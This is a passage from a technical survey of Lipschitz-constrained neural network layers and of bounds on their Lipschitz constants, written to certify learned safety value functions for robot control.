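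Each choice of T gives a layer. Spectral normalization sets every diagonal entry to ‖W‖². The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) sets the i-th entry to Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij, the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For the matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 1, AOL gives T the entries 9 and 1, so the layer becomes the identity, with slope 1 in both directions. AOL also needs neither power iteration nor an inverse. But if the columns of W overlap in complicated ways, the row sums can exceed what the condition requires, and the layer then shrinks its input more than necessary.

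The condition also yields residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b).

The activation σ is inside the layer here, and its slope must be between 0 and 1. ReLU and tanh meet this condition, but activations that sort their inputs don't.

With T = ‖W‖² I this is the convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues,

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) W σ(Wᵀx + b).

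If W has a single column w and σ is ReLU, the layer reflects every point on one side of the plane w·x + b = 0 across the plane and leaves the other points where they are. This folds space along the plane, which can't move two points further apart. For a general W, Meunier and colleagues observe that Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is the gradient of a convex function whose slope changes at a rate of at most ‖W‖². The largest step size for which a gradient step on any such function never moves two points further apart is 2/‖W‖².

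The CPL needs the spectral norm and therefore power iteration. Its output has the same width as its input. To feed a 12-variable state into layers of width 256, the program pads the state with zeros, and at the end it keeps only the output values it needs. Both operations are 1-Lipschitz. Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers without the usual stabilising techniques, but they warn that the layers may not express every 1-Lipschitz function.

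The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) of Araujo and colleagues replaces the single number ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each hidden unit:

T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j / q_i,

where the q_i are positive numbers that training adjusts along with W. This removes the power iteration and lets the network decide which units to shrink. The program should store each q_i as an exponential, which keeps it positive. The original code instead added 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the layer was then no longer 1-Lipschitz.

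### Sandwich layers

The constructions built from normalised or orthogonal matrices limit the linear part to 1 and then apply an activation that can only lose slope. Wang and Manchester put the activation between two matrices and constrain the two together:

h_out = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B h_in + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix with entries e^(d_i), and the d_i are free. To get A and B, the program applies a Cayley transform for rectangular matrices to free matrices X and Y:

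Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

When the layer has one input and one output, A and B are single numbers with A² + B² = 1. The layer's steepest slope is 2|AB|, which is at most 1. For example, Y = 0.5 gives A = 0.6 and B = −0.8, so the slope is at most 0.96. Ψ rescales each unit before the activation and reverses the scaling afterwards. With ReLU this only rescales the bias, but with tanh training can use it to stretch or compress each unit's curve.

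Wang and Manchester prove that sandwich layers without an activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz linear layer, including those that shrink some directions, so they are less restrictive than orthogonal layers. In a stack of sandwich layers, each layer's matrix Aᵀ is applied directly before the next layer's matrix B, so an engineer can multiply the two together after training. This gives an ordinary feedforward network that needs no extra computation to run. The merged matrices can have spectral norms above 1 even though the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, because the proof treats neighbouring layers jointly. Training requires computing a matrix inverse for each layer.

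Wang and Manchester timed four kinds of layer on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images:

| Layer | Parameters and time per pass through the data, small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 3 million, 18 s | 48 million, 73 s |
| Orthogonal | 3 million, 20 s | 48 million, 55 s |
| SLL | 41 million, 29 s | 118 million, 121 s |
| Sandwich | 3 million, 19 s | 48 million, 78 s |

The SLL networks used a different and much larger architecture, so their training times aren't directly comparable. Among the small networks of equal size, the choice of layer changes training time by about a tenth. A value network for a dozen state variables is even smaller, so training time is a weak reason to prefer one layer over another.

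### From a constant of 1 to any L_V

Every construction so far gives a 1-Lipschitz network g. To allow a slope of up to L_V, the designer multiplies the output by L_V, or the input, or splits the factor between them as Wang and Manchester do:

V(x) = √L_V · g(√L_V · x).

With ReLU activations and free biases, all three versions can represent the same functions, because ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any positive c. They can still train differently, since the factor changes the size of the numbers inside the network. Miyato and colleagues also consider making the scale trainable. Training then determines the bound, so it is known at the end but can't be chosen in advance.

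The robot-and-wall example requires a slope of 2.24, so L_V = 2.5 is slightly more than enough. A 1-Lipschitz network could instead learn V/2.5, which has the same sign as V everywhere and a Lipschitz constant below 1. This rescaling is harmless, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for a certificate, because it divides both the outputs and the threshold L_V · ρ by 2.5.

### Metres, radians and metres per second

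A Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change per unit of distance between states. If the state includes both metres and metres per second, that distance depends on the choice of units, and so does the constant.

In the robot and wall example, the steepest slope is 2.24 if a metre counts as much as a metre per second. On the grid of 1,000 squares of side 0.2, a sample passes if its output exceeds 2.24 × 0.141, or about 0.32. If the designer records position in centimetres instead, the slope in position falls to 0.01 and the slope in speed stays at 2, so L_V falls to 2.00. But the region now measures 1,000 by 4, so 1,000 squares that cover it have a side of 2, and each spans 2 cm of position and 2 m/s of speed. The radius ρ rises to 1.41 and the threshold to 2.83, about nine times as high for the same robot and number of samples.

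It is better to count 1 m/s as 2 m. The steepest slope is then 1 along each axis, and L_V is √2. With 1,000 samples again, one for each of 40 × 25 rectangles measuring 0.25 m by 0.16 m/s, the threshold falls to about 0.29. It is sensible to scale the variables so that the value is about equally steep along each of them.

In practice, a program divides each state variable x_i by a scale s_i before passing it to the network. This division is itself a layer, so the composition rule applies to it. If the network has constant L_z in the scaled variables, its constant in the original ones is at most L_z divided by the smallest s_i. For example, dividing an angle by a standard deviation of 0.05 radians multiplies the slope in that angle by 20.

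Scaling can also make a cap much too tight. If the designer maps the robot's ranges of 10 m and 4 m/s onto 0 to 1, the true value has a slope of up to 10 in scaled position and 8 in scaled speed, so the network needs a constant of at least 12.8. A cap of 2.5 would let V change by only 0.25 per metre. Many training programs also keep updating their scales from running averages of the data. The engineer has to freeze the scales before certifying, and has to measure the cover radius in the same variables as the network's constant.

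Angles of −180 and 180 degrees are the same position but are far apart as numbers. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle solves this without raising the Lipschitz bound, because the straight-line distance between two points on a unit circle is never longer than the arc between them.

### Bounding the policy

In continuous control, the program often evaluates the critic Q at the action that the actor proposes. The learned value is then V(x) = Q(x, π(x)), and a bound on Q alone no longer suffices, because a small change in the state could make the policy jump to a very different action. If Q has constant L_Q in the state and action together, and the policy has constant L_π, then V has a constant of at most

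L_Q · √(1 + L_π²).

With L_Q = 2.5 and L_π = 2, this is 5.6. The policy's constant also affects how far apart two neighbouring states can be one step later, which matters for proving that a set is control-invariant.

The same layers also bound the Lipschitz constant of a policy, which outputs a list of numbers instead of one. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use them for both a controller and the function used to prove it stable. They clip each action to its permitted range, which can't increase the constant because clipping never moves two numbers further apart. They also suggest giving the controller a larger Lipschitz bound if a small one makes it too cautious.

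Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of an actor for the humanoid robot TOCABI. They wanted to stop the robot from shaking, not to certify it. Policies trained in simulation often learn to switch joint torques more abruptly than real motors can follow. The actor has two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and commands 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Shin and colleagues applied spectral normalization to every layer and multiplied the last one by a coefficient λ, so the mean action changes by at most λ per unit of change in the observation.

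In simulation, the motion was jittery with λ = 1, the policy failed to learn with λ = 0.1, and λ = 0.2 worked best. At 0.2, the average change in torque from one step to the next was 9.3, compared with 27.4 for an unconstrained policy and 9.8 for one trained with a gradient penalty. The difference between 9.3 and 9.8 is small compared with the spread in both results. Spectral normalization had a clearer advantage in memory, using 12.1 GB on the graphics card compared with 19.0 GB for the gradient penalty, which has to compute and store extra gradients.

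On the real robot, the unconstrained policy vibrated and could not walk, while both smoothed policies walked in all three 5-second tests. The policy with spectral normalization followed the commanded velocity less accurately than the one with the gradient penalty, with an average squared error of 0.032 versus 0.016 in forward walking.

This actor needs more work before an engineer could use it in a proof. Its 49 inputs include a height in metres, angles in radians and joint speeds, but a single λ counts one unit of each equally. The inputs also include the previous action, so a certificate would have to include that action in the state. The training program runs only a short power iteration, so an engineer would have to rerun it to convergence on the final weights. λ applies to the network's output, so any factor that converts this output into torque multiplies the bound.

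The loss of tracking accuracy may come partly from the type of layer. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares bounded policies on swinging up a pendulum and playing the video game Pong. Policies with smaller bounds withstood noise and deliberate attacks better than unconstrained ones, but spectral normalization severely reduced performance without disturbances. Sandwich layers improved robustness without that loss. Shin and colleagues did not test sandwich layers on the humanoid, so it is not known whether these layers would have kept the robot steady with less loss of accuracy.

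## How close is the bound to the network's true constant?

A network built with a cap of 2.5 on its slope might have a steepest slope of only 1 after training. The ball argument still has to use the proven bound, so it requires an output above 2.5ρ from every sample when an output above ρ would be enough.

### Why the product overshoots

Consider two linear layers with no activation between them:

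W₁ = diag(1, 0.1), W₂ = (0.1, 1).

The first layer, W₁, keeps the first coordinate unchanged and scales the second by 0.1, so its spectral norm is 1. The second layer, W₂, adds 0.1 times the first coordinate to the second, so its norm is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. The product of the norms is therefore about 1.005, but the combined map W₂W₁ = (0.1, 0.1) has a norm of only about 0.141. The product is larger because W₂ responds mostly to the second coordinate, which W₁ has already shrunk. It would be exact only if W₁ mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction to which W₂ responds most.

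The bound is 7.1 times the true constant. To keep the threshold L_V · ρ the same, the engineer has to make ρ 7.1 times smaller, which takes 7.1 times as many samples along each axis. With four state variables, the number of samples grows by a factor of about 2,550.

The product also depends on how the weights represent the function. Adding a ReLU between the two layers leaves the true constant at 0.141. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the function, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). Doing this to the second unit turns W₁ into the identity and W₂ into (0.1, 0.1), and the product falls to exactly the true constant. Rescaling in the other direction increases the product without limit. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent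 one with an arbitrarily large product. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds networks that approximate x² in different ways. In one representation, one of the bounds it compares grows linearly and all the others grow exponentially.

Activations are another source of error. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has slope 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so its constant is 1. Its input weights are (3, 2) and its output weights are (1, −1), and the product of their norms is about 5.1. The product bound relies only on the fact that ReLU never enlarges a distance, so it also allows for a slope of −1, which could make the two terms add instead of cancel.

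### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and coauthors introduced in 2019, uses the fact that the slope of ReLU or tanh lies between 0 and 1. If a hidden unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, this means that Δz(Δv − Δz) is never negative. LipSDP gives each unit a non-negative multiplier and combines these inequalities into a single condition. For one hidden layer, the condition is that the symmetric matrix

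[ −L²·I, W₁ᵀT ]
[ T·W₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalues, where T is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. If any T satisfies it, the network is L-Lipschitz. A solver looks for the T that allows the smallest L, which is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, describe LipSDP's bounds as the tightest available with a polynomial-time guarantee.

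For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), LipSDP proves a bound of 3 with multipliers 1 and 1.5. It can't go lower because its condition contains no biases. With a bias of −2 on the second unit, the function becomes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which has slope 3 between x = 0 and x = 1.

Kuang and colleagues give a more extreme case, where y = ReLU(1000x) feeds into z = ReLU(−1000y). The output is always 0, so the true constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. LipSDP can't improve on this because its bound doesn't depend on the biases, and with a positive bias on the second unit the network would have a slope of that size.

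Some methods fall between the product bound and LipSDP and take less computation than LipSDP. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places the loop transformation there. This transformation splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. ReLU(z) is z/2 + |z|/2, and the remainder has a slope of at most one half. In the example with W₁ = diag(1, 0.1), the linear parts contribute half of 0.141 and the remainders half of 1.005. LipSDP also has a faster variant that uses a single multiplier for each layer.

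| Bound for the two-layer ReLU example | Value | Samples in four dimensions, relative to the true constant |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1.005 | 2,550 |
| Loop transformation | 0.573 | 270 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 0.555 | 240 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 0.141 | 1 |

LipSDP's matrix grows with the number of layers, and the solving time grows much faster. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tested randomly generated networks of 30 to 70 layers, for which standard LipSDP exceeded a one-hour limit. Users can split such a network into blocks of 10 layers and multiply the blocks' bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. ECLipsE, an earlier method by the same researchers, replaces the large problem with one small problem per layer, so its solving time grows linearly with depth. Another version solves each small problem with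 a formula and takes almost no time, but its bounds are looser.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the problem into one about eigenvalues without changing the best achievable bound. A value network usually has only a few layers, and the engineer has to compute its global constant only once, so even a slow method may be practical.

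### Why not compute the constant exactly?

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the exact constant is NP-hard to compute even for ReLU networks with a single input. The proof starts from MAX-2SAT, the logic problem of finding the largest number of two-part conditions that can hold at once. For n true-or-false variables, a network of moderate size can divide an interval into 2ⁿ pieces, one for each assignment of the variables. The slope on each piece is proportional to the number of conditions the assignment satisfies, so finding the steepest piece solves MAX-2SAT.

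Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the true constant to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5 percent, for every network. Exact solvers based on branch and bound or mixed-integer programming exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### A separate constant for each ball

The ball argument involves only states at most ρ from a sample, so the slope elsewhere doesn't matter. If L_i bounds the slope inside the ball around x_i, the test V(x_i) > L_i · ρ is enough to show that V is positive throughout the ball.

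Bound propagation finds such local constants by computing the range of inputs each hidden unit can receive when x stays in the ball. In the earlier example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), both units receive only positive inputs in the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, so both ReLUs have slope 1 and the local constant is 1. In the ball of the same radius around x = −1, both units are off and the local constant is 0. The slopes are undetermined only when the ball contains 0, and the bound is then still 3.

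ECLipsE-Gen-Local does this layer by layer. It evaluates the network at the centre of the ball and bounds how far each unit's input can move from its value there. These ranges narrow the limits on each activation's slope, and the narrower limits go into the small semidefinite problem for that layer. Biases now affect the bound, because they help determine which units are on.

Local bounds require one calculation for each sample instead of one for the whole network. With a million samples, only the variant that uses formulas is likely to be practical. Local bounds also need small balls. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over a large domain, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method for large domains because it takes less computation and gives nearly the same answer.

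### How large is the gap in practice?

Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the product was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. Depth and training explain much of this range.

Xu and Sivaranjani generated a random network with 30 layers of 128 units each. Its product bound was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while its gradient at the centre of the test region had a length of only 0.0015. As they shrank the region, their certified bound fell until it nearly matched the gradient's length. The bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 for their most accurate variant and 1/125 for one that needs less computation.

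Shallow, trained networks have much smaller gaps. Kuang and colleagues examined a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The product was 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling of the hidden units gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half the improvement in about a tenth of the time. Even the modest 1.5-fold reduction from 26.78 to 17.88 would save about four fifths of the samples in four dimensions and more than 99 percent in twelve.

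Xu and Sivaranjani compared local bounds with the product on another MNIST network, which had three hidden layers of 128 units and was trained with a penalty on its gradients. They used each bound to certify how far an image can change without changing its classification. The average certified distance was 6.14 times larger with local bounds. These networks classify images and have hundreds of inputs, so the ratios are only a rough guide to a value network with a dozen.

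### Do constrained designs narrow it?

Orthogonal layers remove the problem in the first example, where W₁ shrinks a direction that W₂ depends on. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a chain of square linear layers that together compute the identity, the product is exact if and only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. With ReLU between the layers, the product can still be too high.

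An activation that only sorts its inputs avoids this, but the first layer can still leave a gap. That layer expands a dozen state variables into perhaps 256 units, and a gradient can shrink as it passes back through, even if the layer's columns are orthonormal.

Sandwich layers narrow the gap in a different way. Wang and Manchester construct the weights to satisfy LipSDP's condition, so their bound already includes LipSDP's improvement over the product bound. The remaining gap comes from the effect of biases and from any slope that the bound allows but the trained network does not reach.

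Kuang and colleagues provide indirect evidence by training MNIST classifiers under ten different caps. If all designs obey the same proven cap, the one with the lowest training loss probably uses the most of the slope the cap allows, although it may simply be easier to train. At a cap of 10, the loss was 0.00031 for convex potential layers, 0.00044 for sandwich layers and 0.0166 for almost-orthogonal layers. An ordinary ReLU network reached 0.0033 when its product was added to the loss, with a weight that rose whenever the product exceeded the cap. At a cap of 100, this network had a slightly lower loss than sandwich layers, so training can tighten even the simple product if the loss includes it. The practical differences were small, with every method classifying between 98.05 and 98.79 percent of the test images correctly at every cap.

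The paper's own activation, which replaces each number z with the pair (cos z, sin z), gave the lowest loss at seven of the ten caps. The pair moves around a circle at constant speed as z changes, so the activation's slope never shrinks. The activation also makes biases unnecessary, and removing them can tighten the bound. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is 0 everywhere, but the product for a layer written this way is 2. If the layer uses cos x and sin x instead, both coefficients are 0, and so is the product.

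Computing a tighter bound after training has a limited effect if the network was trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate does not by itself produce large certificates. For a value network, a tighter bound lowers the threshold but does not raise the outputs at samples near the zero level set.

### Is the number an upper bound?

A bound that is too low invalidates the proof, while an overly high one only requires more samples than necessary. Power iteration can produce a bound that is too low because its estimates approach the spectral norm from below. More iterations usually correct this, but not always. For example, if a weight matrix stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, power iteration started along the second axis gives an estimate of 1 in every round, although the true norm is 3.

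Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with M₀ = W and repeats

M_{k+1} = M_kᵀM_k.

Each round squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates. After n rounds, the bound is the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm of M_n (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the bound is valid after any number of rounds. For the same W, the bounds after zero, one and two rounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006. The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, it starts at 22.6 and falls to 1.10 after five rounds and 1.003 after ten.

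In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) used Gram iteration in a program that computes Lipschitz bounds and certifies classifications. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. In the process, they found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and coauthors that uses power iteration.

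The first flaw came from a guard against division by zero. After each round of power iteration, the earlier program divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. If a layer's weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is large compared with the length, and the vector shrinks a little more each time. For a layer whose only weight is 0.00001, the program returned 0.0000094. A similar guard broke the guarantee of the original SLL code.

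Tobler and colleagues turned this small error into a large one. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the classifications unchanged. The certifier then reported that 9,842 of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of length up to 1.58. The researchers found changes within that limit that altered the classification of 8,682 of these images.

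The second flaw was in the final comparison. The earlier certifier accepted an input at any distance if its output scores were all equal, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. The equivalent mistake for a safety value function would be to certify a ball around a state where V is exactly 0.

### Rounding errors

The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds very small numbers to 0. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the earlier program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and so certified every output against any change to the input. Tobler and colleagues avoid this by using exact fractions. To stop the fractions growing too long, their program cuts each matrix to 16 decimal places after every round and adds a proven bound on the error. It also rounds square roots upwards.

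The safe calculation was almost as tight as the earlier, unsafe program. On a network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images, compared with 95.76 percent. Adversarial attacks showed that the true share of robust images could be at most 1.72 percentage points higher. The Lipschitz bound is close to a plain product of norms, but it is probably so tight here because the training method included it in the loss. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one with larger colour images as input.

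The verified program handles only ReLU networks without biases, and its specification models the network itself as running in exact arithmetic. A real controller evaluates V in floating point. An engineer can account for the rounding error in V(x_i) by bounding it and subtracting the bound from the output before comparing the result with L_V · ρ.

Semidefinite bounds also need checking. The original LipSDP paper allowed multiplier matrices with off-diagonal entries, which would give tighter bounds, but Pauli and colleagues point out that the lemma used to justify this was wrong. Solvers can also return multipliers that slightly violate the matrix condition the bound requires, so Xu and Sivaranjani recheck the matrix after each solve and, if it fails, switch to multipliers from a looser method.

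### Slopes measured from samples

It may seem easier to estimate the constant from data, by evaluating the function at many states and taking the steepest slope between any two:

|V(x_j) − V(x_k)| / ‖x_j − x_k‖.

The change in value between two sampled states, divided by the distance between them, is at most the true constant, so the largest such ratio is a lower bound. The largest gradient norm at any set of sampled states is also a lower bound. Using either estimate in the ball argument is circular, because the argument needs a bound that rules out sharp dips between samples, and the estimate misses any dip that no sample hits.

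A network's constant need not be estimated this way, because its weights are available. For the dynamics, however, an engineer may have only a simulator or recorded data. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*. They warn that common formulas for inflating the measured maximum are provably unreliable. Their method fits a smooth probability density to all the measured slopes and takes the largest slope at which the density is still above a small threshold. With enough data, this gives the right constant with high probability, provided the data covers a region where the function is steepest. A certificate that relies on such an estimate is therefore only as certain as those assumptions.

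Sampled gradients still help judge how loose a proven bound is. If the proven constant of a value network is 2.5 and the largest gradient norm at any sample is 2.1, the true constant lies between the two, so a tighter method could lower the bound by at most 16 percent.

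## When does the network's output behave like a distance to the boundary?

The ball argument fixes a radius ρ and requires an output above L_V · ρ. An engineer can also use it in reverse and read a radius off the output. Let x be a state with positive output and y the nearest state where V is 0. Then

V(x) = V(x) − V(y) ≤ L_V · ‖x − y‖,

so the zero level set is at least V(x)/L_V away from x. With L_V = 2.5, an output of 1.0 proves that V is positive within a radius of 0.4, almost three times the 0.141 that the first robot grid required. In a 1-Lipschitz network the output is itself the radius.

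This distance is measured to the network's own zero level set, which may not be the boundary of the true safe set. *Surface Reconstruction from Range Scans Under Visibility Constraints* (Lenain, Boyer and Ponce, 2026) reconstructs objects from laser scans with a 1-Lipschitz network that is positive outside the object and 0 on its surface. To find where a ray first hits the surface, the program moves along the ray by the current output, evaluates the network again and repeats. No step can cross the surface, because the output at each stop is the radius of a ball around that point that is free of the surface. On clean simulated scans, these balls covered 76.7 percent of the free space around the objects. But the guarantee applies only to the reconstructed surface, so a ball can overlap a part of the real object that the reconstruction misses.

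### Slope 1 and the signed distance

The radius V(x)/L_V equals the true distance only if V falls at the full rate L_V along the entire shortest path to the boundary. A signed distance function, whose magnitude is the distance to a set's boundary and whose sign shows the side, does this with a slope of 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that this function is 1-Lipschitz. If z is the boundary point nearest to y, the distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − z‖, which is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y to the boundary. If x and y are on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most ‖x − y‖.

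A function can have a slope of magnitude 1 almost everywhere without being a signed distance, as *ViscoReg* (2025) shows with zigzag functions. On the interval from 0 to 1, the distance to the nearer end is 0.5 at the midpoint. Another function rises from 0 to 0.3 with slope 1, falls to 0.1 at the midpoint with slope -1, and mirrors this on the other half. It is also 0 only at the two ends, but its value at the midpoint certifies a radius of only 0.1.

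This can't happen close to the boundary. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proves that a smooth function with slope 1 on an open region containing its zero level set equals the signed distance near that level set. A path of steepest descent from x lowers the function by 1 per unit of length, so it reaches the boundary after a length equal to the output. The boundary is therefore no further away than the output, and the Lipschitz bound means it is no closer. In the zigzag, paths that start near the midpoint stop at the crease there before reaching the boundary. Some crease is unavoidable if the boundary is curved, because the only smooth functions with slope 1 on the whole space are affine.

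### Why ReLU layers lose slope

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the output from the last layer back to the input. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, none can lengthen the gradient, so the gradient at the input can have norm 1 only if every layer preserves its length. ReLU can shorten it because it zeroes the gradient's component at every inactive unit.

The absolute value |x| is the simplest example. An unconstrained network can write it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) both have norm √2, and scaling them down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, with half the slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse prove a general version in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activations are 1-Lipschitz, elementwise and nondecreasing, then any such network with slope 1 almost everywhere is linear.

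Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides the hidden units into groups and sorts the values in each. MaxMin is the version with groups of two. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the gradient's norm. For example, input weights (1, −1)/√2 give two hidden units with values x/√2 and −x/√2, which MaxMin sorts into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights (1, −1)/√2 then give |x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero.

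The weights must also preserve the gradient's norm. Anil and colleagues show that if a norm-constrained network has slope 1 almost everywhere, each of its weight matrices can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. Restricting the network to orthogonal weights therefore doesn't exclude any function of this kind that it could otherwise represent.

One experiment tested MaxMin activations and orthogonal weights by training networks to make their average output as much higher as possible on one set of images than on another. A network scores higher if it makes better use of its permitted slope. On MNIST digits and generated imitations, ReLU with spectral normalization scored 0.95. Replacing only ReLU with MaxMin raised the score to 1.36, replacing only spectral normalization with orthogonal weights raised it to 1.40, and making both changes raised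 it to 2.16.

They also trained networks to reproduce cones, which measure distance from a point. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 51 percent of the best possible score, MaxMin networks reached 87 percent, and networks that sort the entire layer reached 100 percent. With seven layers, ReLU networks reached only 60 percent.

The theorem does not cover residual layers. For example, the single-column convex potential layer contains a ReLU but still preserves the gradient's length, because it folds space along a plane and so either leaves the gradient unchanged or reflects it.

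### Training the slope up to 1

A network that can reach slope 1 need not do so, since a constant function is also 1-Lipschitz. Many programs use a gradient penalty with a target slope of 1, called an eikonal penalty, but this does not guarantee a slope of 1 between the samples. *A Unit-Gradient Neural Variational Method for Anisotropic Eikonal Equations* (2026) instead gives the network a second output, a vector of length 1 that represents the gradient. This does not by itself bound the slope of the distance output.

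The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (hKR) loss relies on a 1-Lipschitz architecture for the cap and pushes the slope up towards it. Label each sample y = +1 if it lies outside an object and y = −1 if it lies inside. The loss is the average over samples of

−y · f(x) + λ · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

The first term rewards large positive outputs outside and large negative ones inside. With the slope capped at 1, the function can achieve both only by rising as steeply as allowed from inside to outside. This term can't locate the boundary, because with equal numbers of inside and outside samples, adding a constant to f does not change the term's average. The second term places the boundary by penalising any output that has the wrong sign or lies closer to 0 than the margin m.

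*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss to separate normal data from everything else. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) applies it to shapes in two and three dimensions. It proves that if all samples lie more than m from the boundary, then among 1-Lipschitz functions with no hinge penalty, the one that minimizes the loss's first term equals the signed distance at points more than m from the boundary. Closer to the boundary, the function is off by at most 2m. An obstacle thinner than 2m contains no samples under this condition, so the function need not be negative inside it.

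Training needs only inside and outside labels, not measured distances. Coiffier and Béthune used 20 SLL layers of width 128, with about 330,000 parameters, and set m to 0.01 for objects scaled to fit a box of side 1. They extracted the surface from a trained network and compared the network's output with the distance to that surface at 100,000 random points. The output never exceeded the distance, while every other method they tested overestimated it at some points. The architecture guarantees that their network never overestimates, so the test mainly shows how the unconstrained networks fail.

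Accuracy at the boundary was worse. The network missed details of a wicker chair and closed the holes at the ends of a shirt's sleeves. A 1-Lipschitz network fitted directly to known distances reproduced the surface more accurately. A smaller m recovers slightly more detail but makes training less stable. The capacity needed in n dimensions also grows roughly as (1/m)ⁿ. If that rate held for a value network with 12 state variables, halving m would multiply the required capacity by 4,096.

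Lenain and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on their scans. With their own loss function, the average gap between the reconstructed and true surfaces was 0.158 in the benchmark's units. It rose to 0.576 in a variant with the hKR loss and to 3.013 in one with the eikonal penalty, although they ran each variant only once per shape. They instead divide the network by the steepest slope found at 32,000 points, which reduced the gap from 0.199 to 0.163 in a separate comparison. But dividing by a sampled slope loses the certificate. A misplaced boundary is a more serious fault in a safety value function than a small radius, so these results are a reason for caution about losses that push the slope to 1.

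### Slope 1 by construction

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues designed classifiers whose architecture ensures that the difference between any two class scores has slope 1 almost everywhere. Using normalised images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the certified radius with the smallest change a search algorithm found that altered the classification.

| Network | Certified radius divided by distance found | Accuracy |
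|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 1-Lipschitz | 0.26 | 78.7% |
| LargeConvNet, 1-Lipschitz | 0.44 | 79.0% |
| LipConvNet5, 1-Lipschitz | 0.52 | 78.0% |
| Unit-gradient network with MaxMin | 0.96 | 72.6% |

The unit-gradient network gives a nearly exact radius but loses about six percentage points of accuracy. On images without normalisation, it lost under two points, and its ratio was 0.71, compared with at most 0.58 for the others.

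This design suits images better than robots. To preserve the norm of every gradient, each layer's matrix must have orthonormal rows, so no layer can have more outputs than inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so its layers can be wide. A robot's 12-variable state would limit every hidden layer to 12 units, unless the designer widens the first layer and gives up the guarantee of slope 1.

### The safety value is not a signed distance

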